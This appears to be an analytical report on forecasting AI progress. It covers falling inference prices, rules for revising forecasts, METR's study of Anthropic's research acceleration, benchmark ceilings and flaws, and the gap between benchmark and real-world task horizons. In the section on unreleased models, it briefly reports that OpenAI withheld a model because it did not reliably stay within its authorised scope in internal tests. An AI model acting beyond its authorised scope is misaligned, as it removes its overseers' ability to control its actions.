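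Differences in the periods covered explain some of the gap. Cottier and colleagues' data end soon after Zhu's period begins, and most of the decline in Zhu's period came in 2025. But Emberson and Roodman's data also cover Zhu's months. The OECD's quality-adjusted index, which Zhu cites, covers March 2023 to January 2025 and falls by 0.88 log points a year, a factor of 2.4 (own arithmetic). This index of the broader market fell much more slowly than threshold prices did in the same years.

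The level of the threshold also matters. Several models had already reached Zhu's thresholds by January 2025, so the steepest part of the decline may have been over. But Emberson and Roodman find that prices fall by a factor of 4.7 a year even for levels that are two years old, twice the faster of Zhu's rates. One very cheap model at the start of Zhu's window could also produce a slow decline, since later models would have little room to undercut it.

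Counting tokens per answer might explain part of the remaining difference. If newer models need fewer tokens to reach an old score, the cost of an answer falls faster than the token price. This can't explain Cottier and colleagues' results, which use token prices. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models, months and thresholds, so much of the difference between 2 times and 13 times a year remains unexplained.

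The fastest rates of price decline may overstate the savings on real work. The cheapest model at a given score is often a small one distilled from a larger one, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. It also says the decline may slow, because models below a certain size may never be capable general agents.

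A factor of 13 also looks hard to sustain when compared with price declines in other technologies. The fastest decline in Emberson and Roodman's comparison is for DNA sequencing, whose price fell by a factor of 1.84 a year from 2001 to 2025, according to Pplware. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the series for other technologies track market prices of fairly uniform products rather than the lowest price of reaching a score. They are more like Zhu's indexes, and Zhu's hedonic factor of 1.7 is close to the DNA sequencing figure.

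### The price of a completed task

Customers want finished work, and a cheaper token doesn't always make that cheaper:

cost per attempt = tokens used × price per token

Suppose an old model uses 8,000 tokens on a task at $10 per million, which costs 8 cents. A new reasoning model costs $4 per million tokens but uses 30,000, which comes to 12 cents. The cost per attempt rose 50% even though the token price fell 60%. If the new model succeeds 80% of the time and the customer can recognise failures at no cost, each completed task costs an average of 12 / 0.8 = 15 cents (own arithmetic with invented numbers).

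Many models also let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for, so a single model has several costs per task. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that Terra, one of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was never the best choice. For every Terra setting, a Luna or Sol setting scored higher at no extra cost or as high for less, which can't be seen from a list of token prices.

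Zhu tried to build a hedonic index per task but could not establish whether the price rose or fell. Three versions of the index, which start in different months, give annual changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48. All three intervals include zero, and the interval for the +0.31 estimate runs from −0.61 to +1.45.

The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply each model's count to all earlier months. The data therefore miss any change in how many tokens a model used over its lifetime. They also include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some score in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu's result neither confirms nor contradicts their factor of 13. A reliable index per task will require monthly measurements of token use.

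The cost of human time can matter more than either number. If a person spends $2 worth of time checking a task that costs 12 cents in tokens, a thirteenfold drop in the token cost lowers the total by only about 5% (own arithmetic with invented numbers).

### A $100,000 bill in two years

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on tokens and expects to need the same amount of work done two years from now. Its yearly bill would then be 100,000 × e^(2r) if r is the yearly log change in price, or 100,000 / f² if the price falls by a factor of f each year. The table shows the bill at four rates (own arithmetic).

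| What the company does | Rate | Yearly bill after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same model | Fall of 0.07 a year in logs | $87,000 |
| Buys a typical model of the same capability | Fall of 0.51 a year in logs | $36,000 |
| Always switches to the cheapest model with the same benchmark score | Factor of 13 a year | $590 |
| Moves to newer models as the market does | Rise of 0.07 a year in logs | $115,000 |

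The matched-model rate is the right one for a company that keeps the same model, but it averages many models. A single model's price usually stays the same for months and then may change a lot at once, as Luna's did, so a sensible forecast for one model is no change, with some probability of a large cut. The provider might also withdraw the model within two years, and the company would then have to switch.

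The forecasts for the same capability differ by a factor of about 60. Zhu's 95% interval alone ranges from $17,000 to $80,000, and if the flat months of early 2026 are the better guide, the bill stays near $100,000. The $590 figure assumes that the company tests every new model, can switch at once, and cares only about performance that benchmarks measure. It also assumes an average threshold. If the company needs a level of performance that is already two years old, the factor of 4.7 gives about $4,500.

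Few companies can switch all their work to a cheaper model. If half of the work has to stay on the old model and the other half always moves to the cheapest one, the bill is about $43,800, and more than 99% of it is for the half that stayed (own arithmetic). For most budgets, the share of work that can move matters far more than whether the threshold price falls by a factor of 5 or 13 a year.

A company that always wants the newest model shouldn't expect any of these savings. The $115,000 figure uses the average price of all models on sale, because Zhu doesn't track the newest ones separately, and assumes the number of tokens stays the same. If the newer models use three times as many tokens for the same work, the bill is $345,000. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and even a factor of 3 would bring the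 bill to $900,000 (own arithmetic).

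## Revising the forecast when new evidence arrives

The fastest of METR's three doubling times gave a forecast of 566 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, and METR's corrected measurement was 719. Keeping the forecast would ignore the measurement, and switching to 719 would treat a noisy result as exact. The best estimate lies between the two, at a point that depends on how reliable each number is:

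new estimate = old forecast + w × surprise

w = forecast variance / (forecast variance + measurement variance)

The surprise is the measurement minus the forecast, on a log scale for anything that grows by percentages. The weight w is close to 1 when the forecast was uncertain and the measurement precise, and close to 0 in the opposite case. The update is the same inverse-variance average that combined the two GDPx forecasts, rearranged to show how far the old forecast should move.

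### One surprise, worked through

Suppose the forecast had a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and the measurement had one of 0.54, the value implied by METR's interval for Opus 4.5.

1. The surprise is log₂(719/566), or 0.345 doublings.
2. The weight is 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.54²), or 0.46.
3. The forecast moves up by 0.46 × 0.345 = 0.16 doublings, to about 632 minutes.

The revised estimate is also more certain. Its standard deviation is 0.5 × √(1 − w), or 0.37 doublings (own arithmetic).

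Opus 4.6 was harder to measure than Opus 4.5, and its own interval implies a standard deviation of 0.95. That lowers the weight to 0.22 and the revised estimate to 596 minutes. A forecast of METR's published result still resolves at 719 minutes. The revised estimate is a guess at what METR would find with a new set of similar tasks, so it is a better starting point for forecasting the next model.

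The rule works only if the forecaster's original uncertainty was realistic. With the measurement error back at 0.54, a forecaster who started with a standard deviation of 0.2 would move only to 583 minutes, while one who started with 1.0 would move to 681 (own arithmetic). Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to set their ranges too narrow, and a forecaster who does this will adjust too little to new results.

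### Level and slope

A result above the forecast may come from a lucky measurement, an unusually good model, or faster progress. An unusually good model raises the current level of capability, but only faster progress changes the trend's slope, or drift.

The local linear trend model keeps separate estimates of the level and the slope and lets both change over time. The Kalman filter, a standard method for revising such estimates, applies the update rule to each:

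new level = forecast level + w₁ × surprise, where w₁ = P / (P + R)

new slope = old slope + w₂ × surprise, where w₂ = C / (P + R)

P is the variance of the forecast level and R is the measurement variance. C is the covariance between the errors in the level and the slope, which is positive because a growth rate that is too low also makes the next forecast too low.

In an invented example, horizons double every four months, or 0.25 doublings a month, and a new record model arrives every three months. The forecaster's standard deviations are 0.4 doublings for the current level, 0.05 doublings a month for the slope and 0.5 doublings for each measurement. Between models, random shocks also change the level and the slope, with standard deviations of 0.3 doublings and 0.02 doublings a month.

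Over three months, error in the slope contributes a standard deviation of 0.15 doublings to a forecast whose total standard deviation is 0.52. That is about 8% of the variance, so faster growth is unlikely to explain most of a single surprise. If the first result is 0.5 doublings above the forecast, the estimated level rises by 0.26 doublings and the estimated slope by 0.007 doublings a month. The change in level accounts for about three quarters of the resulting increase in the one-year forecast.

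The table shows what happens if each new result is again 0.5 doublings above the latest forecast (own arithmetic).

| High results in a row | Slope (doublings per month) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.257 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 3.4 |

After the first surprise, the forecast already allows for one unusually good model, so a second surprise in the same direction needs another explanation. Faster growth becomes more plausible with each such surprise. If the second result had been 0.5 doublings below the forecast, the doubling time would have returned to about 4.1 months.

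A forecaster can also test directly whether the slope has changed. In its April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and tested them on results it had held back. It did this because a flexible curve can fit the full chart well just by following noise.

### Evidence that should count for less

The rule assumes that measurement errors are independent and average zero. AI evidence often breaks both assumptions.

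Results that share tasks, models or data also share errors. If n results have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, together they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. By this formula, four results with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent ones. If dozens of news outlets report the same estimate from the same study, the forecaster should count it once.

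Interpreting companies' own figures usually requires more assumptions than their precision suggests. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If the new code used twice as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase would shrink to fourfold (own arithmetic).

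Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem, because earlier studies found that people overestimate it. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of the earlier findings.

Controlled experiments also have flaws that can hide progress. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that developers who returned for a second trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. But some developers had declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work greatly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this experimental method "now unreliable" and says the true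 speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

High results also get more publicity. If an evaluator tests five equally capable models and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings, the best result will on average be 0.63 doublings too high, or about 1.5 times the true horizon (own arithmetic). A forecaster who hears only about the best result should subtract roughly this amount before calculating the surprise. If the direction of the error is unknown, the forecaster should instead use a larger measurement variance, which gives the result less weight.

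### AI Futures' revision of early 2026

Large revisions often mix new evidence with changes in how the forecaster measures or defines things. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) in April. The update forecasts when AI will be able to take over all the coding work at a leading AI company. In about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, each roughly a year and a half earlier.

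Naam points out that forecasts like these often build on METR's time horizons. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, and the table uses a simple trend forecast to show how much that change alone could matter. Suppose a forecaster expects full automation of coding when the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. The first row starts from Opus 4.5 and uses the old suite's doubling time since 2023. Each later row makes one further change (own arithmetic).

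| Change | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| None: version 1.0 of the suite | November 2029 |
| Use version 1.1 instead | December 2028 |
| Add the result for Opus 4.6 at face value | September 2028 |
| Require only 1,000 hours | May 2028 |

The total revision is about 18 months, close to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. More than half of it comes from the new task suite, four months come from lowering the threshold, and less than three months come from the new model. Applying the update rule to the new model's result, instead of taking that result at face value, would reduce the model's share to between two and five weeks.

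This illustration doesn't reconstruct AI Futures' own model, which includes much more than a trend line. The better task suite is a good reason to revise the forecast because it corrects the estimate of how fast models had been improving all along, but it doesn't show that progress sped up in early 2026. A forecaster who treats the whole 18 months as a sign of acceleration, and then shortens the doubling time again, counts the same evidence twice.

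Lowering the threshold changes the definition. That may be sensible, but no new measurement required it. A revision is clearest when it first applies the old method to the new data, then changes the method and reports the resulting difference separately.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published much stronger evidence of acceleration, though outsiders cannot check most of it. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

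METR's estimate of 1.9 for the acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included unreleased Anthropic models and dated them by the day most of the company's employees got access.

That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only errors in the models' scores. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and Infobae writes that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. With models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4.

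METR says that drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Every later rate is compared with the earlier one, so if the earlier rate was 20% below normal, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5 without any change in recent progress (own arithmetic).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In this judgement, they gave very little weight to polls in which staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

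#### What outsiders can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

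Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying they protect commercial secrets and keep other companies from learning how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

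Forecasters shouldn't assume that developers' public figures are always exaggerated, since in at least one case the figure was too low. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

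#### How forecasters responded

People reacted differently largely because they had different expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi. Zvi had expected rapid acceleration and made only minor changes. He argues that anyone who had to revise heavily had made a mistake earlier. That is too harsh as a general rule, since a good forecaster will sometimes be surprised, but it is fair if the evidence was already public.

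Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research its models lead. He projected that they would lead most of it by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation and METR's index use different data from the same company, so they aren't fully independent.

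Naam is more sceptical about what such trends mean for real work. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. He uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable detail. His argument and METR's result could both be right, since METR measured well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the gains extend to messier ones.

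#### Applying the rule

Suppose a forecaster had expected Anthropic's rate to be 1.3 times the old one, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logs. METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 but doesn't state its probability. If the range extends one standard deviation each way, METR's standard deviation is 0.42. METR's estimate then gets a weight of 0.34, and the revised forecast is about 1.5 times the old rate. This is our own arithmetic, and the prior is invented. A forecaster who trusts METR's judgement of the redacted evidence would assume the range extends more than one standard deviation each way, and would revise the forecast further.

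This estimate describes one company, including its unreleased models. For the public frontier, the factor of 1.4 for all developers is more relevant. If index points convert to time horizons as before, progress 1.4 times as fast would shorten the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.1 (own arithmetic). Two weeks later, METR's update of its public measurements still showed a doubling time of about four months. A trend fitted to several years of data reacts slowly to a recent change, so the update is only weak evidence against a speed-up, but it is a good reason not to adopt 3.1 months at once.

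In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, and that mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding and agent skills matter most for speeding up AI research. But for a forecast of Epoch AI's index, this difference is a reason to give Anthropic's less weight.

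### How people revise in practice

The best evidence on how good forecasters revise comes from a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski, Ungar, Mellers and Tetlock, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 probability forecasts on almost 500 questions and measured how often each forecaster updated, how large the changes were, and how often they confirmed their previous forecast.

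In a forecasting tournament, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts, while the less accurate tended to repeat their first judgement or make rare, large revisions. Frequent updaters also gathered more information and improved over time. Some participants received training in probabilistic reasoning, and their smaller updates helped explain why the training made them more accurate.

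Small revisions are not always better. People who made them did better because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. A forecaster who starts badly and limits every revision to two percentage points will stay wrong for longer. Most of the questions also concerned political events over fairly short periods, where news tends to arrive in small pieces, whereas a new AI model can bring several months of expected progress in one day.

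At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from many people, was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2031. In July 2026, the median was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. The date moved later while METR's time horizons were growing faster than before.

About 19 months passed between the two forecasts, and the median date moved later by about as much, so the expected wait was a little over six years both times. Someone who believed in a constant 10% chance each year of the event happening would always have a median wait of 6.6 years, and would have moved the date by about as much without learning anything (own arithmetic). The crowd's membership also changes, so a new median needn't mean that individual forecasters changed their minds.

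Metaculus' definition explains part of the difference from AI Futures' much earlier dates. The Metaculus question requires a system that can also assemble a complicated model car, so rapid progress in coding is only partly relevant. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has no such requirement, and its median in July 2026 was August 2028.

### Telling too much revision from too little

Judging whether someone revises too much or too little takes a record of many revisions, because even a perfect forecaster will sometimes move in the wrong direction. For each revision, the forecaster compares the direction of the change with the direction of the new forecast's error. If outcomes tend to land further in the direction of the change, such as above the new forecast after an upward revision, the revisions were too small. If outcomes tend to fall back towards the old forecast, the revisions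 were too large.

Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast from 10 hours to 12, and the next result is equivalent to 14. One such case may be chance, but if the same thing happens in most of 20 revisions, the weight w is probably too low. The forecaster can then use the first half of the record to pick a higher w and check whether it would have improved the forecasts in the second half. Hess and Orbe's correction of economic forecasts failed, which is a good reason not to skip this check.

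Yes-or-no questions allow another test, which Augenblick and Rabin derived in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). If a forecaster starts with a probability p and follows a question until it is settled, then on average:

sum of squared changes in probability = p × (1 − p)

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the best GDPx score will reach 50% by a given date, so the expected total of the squared changes in the forecast is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecast then moves to 70%, 45%, 80%, 50% and finally 100%, when the score reaches 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.615, more than two and a half times the expected total. An average this high over many questions would show that the forecaster was reacting to noise.

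An average well below p × (1 − p) can mean that the forecaster ignores news or that the starting probabilities were too close to 50%. Suppose a forecaster starts every question at 50% and doesn't revise until it resolves, and 90% of the events happen. Each question still contributes exactly 0.25, so the forecaster passes the test even though the forecasts were poor. The forecaster therefore also has to check whether events given a 50% chance happen about half the time.

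## Recognising when an anchor no longer holds

An anchor is stale when its age, or a change in the circumstances behind it, makes it worse than an available alternative. The updating rule can't correct a stale anchor, because it works only if the old and new numbers still measure the same thing.

### How fast an anchor ages

If a quantity doubles every d months, an unadjusted anchor that is t months old is too low by a factor of:

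2^(t/d)

If time horizons double every four months, a six-month-old measurement is too low by a factor of 2.8. A six-month-old price for reaching a given benchmark score is too high by a factor of 3.6 if that price falls 13-fold a year (own arithmetic).

Adding a drift corrects for an anchor's age only as accurately as the forecaster knows the drift. The last column of the table shows how far apart two forecasts are if one uses METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, and the other its slowest, 196 days (own arithmetic).

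| Age of anchor | Error without adjustment, at four months' doubling | Gap between the two adjusted forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4.8 times |

The measurement error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 0.54 doublings. If the horizon isn't adjusted for its age, the error from age exceeds the measurement error after about two months. If it is adjusted, the gap between the two rates takes 87 days to produce an error of the same size (own arithmetic).

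An anchor's age should be counted from the model's release, because the trend line uses that date. METR added Opus 4.5 to its list 25 days after Anthropic released it, and Opus 4.6 after 15 days, so both figures were already that old when they appeared.

Even a recent anchor can be unusable, though. Five signs are worth checking for, and each has its own test.

### The test has reached its ceiling

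On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had introduced the current task suite only 99 days earlier, with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer as the previous suite. Such a short useful life is not surprising. If horizons double every four months, making the longest tasks twice as long extends it by only four months.

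To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do. As Lee explains, Opus 4.6's success on some of the hardest tasks made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

Forecasters can check for this sign by comparing the published interval with the longest tasks in the suite. If the upper end lies far beyond them, the results establish a minimum for the model's ability but no real maximum. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, although the suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so the problem was visible before METR added its warning.

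Marcus objects that the suite has plenty of room left at 80% success, and even more at 95%. The 80% horizon could therefore be a practical replacement for the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, well inside the range that METR's tasks cover, and METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. But both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so a shortage of hard tasks can affect both. Going much higher than 80% creates other problems. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

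A forecaster who switches from one success level to the other has to switch the whole series, because otherwise the change from 16 hours to about 3 would look like a collapse in ability.

METR published harder tasks in its November update, 196 days after the warning. If time horizons were doubling every four months, they would have tripled in that period (this report's calculation).

### The test turns out to be faulty

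SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real projects. A model writes a fix for each one, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score as low as 83.6% (own arithmetic). The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Because the two faults shift scores in opposite directions, no simple correction can recover the true score.

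Forecasters can run a small version of both checks. They can read a sample of the failures to see whether the model was really wrong, and they can compare its score with its score on fresh problems of similar difficulty. Suppose a model solves 82% of the public problems but only 60 of 100 new ones. The standard deviation of the second score is about five points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 22-point gap (own arithmetic with invented numbers).

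FrontierMath also had many faulty problems, but Epoch AI corrected them and published new scores, so forecasters could keep using the benchmark. Dropping both the latest score and the trend is safer for SWE-bench Verified, because leaked problems may have raised newer models' scores more than older ones'. A replacement benchmark needs the same checks as the original, and OpenAI's audits in 2026 also covered SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

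### The process behind the series has changed

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces a series, after which the old trend no longer applies. It can change the level, the slope or both.

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that shifts in a series' level are a main cause of serious forecast failures, and that restarting from the latest value protects against them. Suppose a series jumps above its trend line by δ and stays that far above it. A forecaster who keeps forecasting from the old line is wrong by δ every time, while one who starts from the latest value is wrong by δ only once, because the anchor then includes the jump.

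Restarting has a price, because the latest value contains its own measurement error. If each measurement has a standard deviation of σ and the old line is otherwise accurate, the mean squared errors of the next forecast are:

old line: σ² + δ²

latest value plus drift: 2σ²

Restarting the line is better when the shift is larger than σ. With σ at 0.54 doublings, the typical error after a restart is 0.76, whether or not the level has shifted. The old line's error is 0.54 if nothing has changed, but 1.14 after a shift of one doubling (own arithmetic). Restarting therefore adds a little error when nothing has changed, but avoids a larger one after a shift of that size. Restarting would also have helped forecast H100 contract prices in 2026, when assuming no change was more accurate than extrapolating the earlier fall.

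A change in slope is harder to handle, because updating the anchor doesn't correct the growth rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth of time horizons at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times before 2024. A forecaster who updated the anchor but kept the old rate would be too low by a factor of 3.3 after a year. Updating the anchor every quarter would limit each miss to a factor of about 1.35 (own arithmetic).

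A forecaster can test for a break by counting misses. A well-calibrated 80% range has a 10% chance of missing on each side. Two misses in a row on the same side should happen about 2% of the time if the errors are independent, so they are a good reason to look for a cause.

The cause of an acceleration affects how long the new trend might last. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. If so, the trend depends on budgets that can't grow at this rate forever. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, attributed most of that company's acceleration to AI assistance, which could be self-reinforcing. The public data aren't enough to settle this disagreement.

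A series can also fail to show a break because it covers only part of the training process. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Perplexity then improved quickly again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the graph's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Even so, a forecaster who anchored on perplexity alone in 2023 would have missed nearly all the progress that followed.

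### The best models are not public

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withheld it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public releases therefore go from GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out on 3 September, to GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, and do not show how capable OpenAI's best model was in between.

METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, so its chart reflects companies' decisions to release models as well as their ability to build them. The chart needs no adjustment for forecasting the best public model, but a forecast of the best model that exists has to add the lead that unreleased models have over public ones. If horizons double every four months, a three-month lead multiplies the horizon by about 1.7.

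A growing delay between finishing and releasing models also makes the public trend look flatter. Suppose the delay grows from one month to four over a year. The public series then shows only nine months of progress in twelve, and a true doubling time of 4 months looks like 5.3 (own arithmetic with invented delays). When companies shorten the delay again, the public series speeds up even if research doesn't. Recording both dates, where companies disclose them, shows whether the delay is changing.

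Companies also disclose less about what goes into their models, which makes the visible trend harder to check. In Costa's sample, 19 of 27 closed systems have no public estimate of training compute, including every closed model from 2026. Only seven of all 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR 50% horizon. A forecaster who suspects that horizon growth has slowed because companies are holding models back usually can't test this against training compute.

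### The score has parted from the target

Many people use time horizons to forecast how much real work AI will do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compares them with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own researchers use AI agents. He estimates that agents complete 80% of research tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

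Capability index scores convert to METR-style horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high by the same comparison.

Whether the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons is growing, as Naam says it is, matters more than its size. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 20 months at METR's rate (own arithmetic). Forecasts of real work would therefore be less than two years early if both horizons were growing equally fast, but the benchmark is the wrong anchor if real-world horizons are growing much more slowly.

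#### What OpenAI's data show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The horizons in the last two rows of the table were calculated from those rates by placing each range at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing an S-shaped curve like METR's through the two points.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
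| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon (own arithmetic) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon (own arithmetic) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's four, but the 80% horizon would have taken almost 19 months to double. Agents improved a lot at long tasks that they used to fail, but the curve flattened, so the 80% horizon hardly moved.

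The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones, because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Still, the October figure is close to Naam's. His conclusion seems right for work that has to be reliable, but considerably too strong for work where succeeding half the time is still useful.

#### Replies to Naam

METR and OpenAI time tasks differently. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project can be much faster, up to ten times as fast by the estimate Naam cites. Dividing the 33-fold gap by ten leaves a factor of 3.3, or about seven months of progress (own arithmetic). But a constant difference like this can't explain why the gap would grow.

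Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in its agents' success may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Success varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

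If researchers moved a tenth of their requests from serving code to monitoring, the average would rise by 5.4 points with no improvement in the model. To produce the whole rise from 23% to 46%, they would have to move more than 40% of all requests (own arithmetic), so the change in mix is unlikely to be the full explanation. A change in mix could also hide progress, since people may give better agents messier tasks of the same length.

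A controlled experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

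The pilot shows that newer models can help people noticeably more on at least one realistic task. But it tested only one task, with a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of work AI does best, and it had less review than METR's full research posts. It is only weak evidence about less well-defined work.

#### Evidence on Naam's side

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's design can't support claims about real jobs at all. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: computers score every task, none involves other autonomous agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR itself found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

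Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark, since the 50% horizon in OpenAI's data grew at a similar pace. But the list is a good explanation of why the share of real work that models can do reliably could lag.

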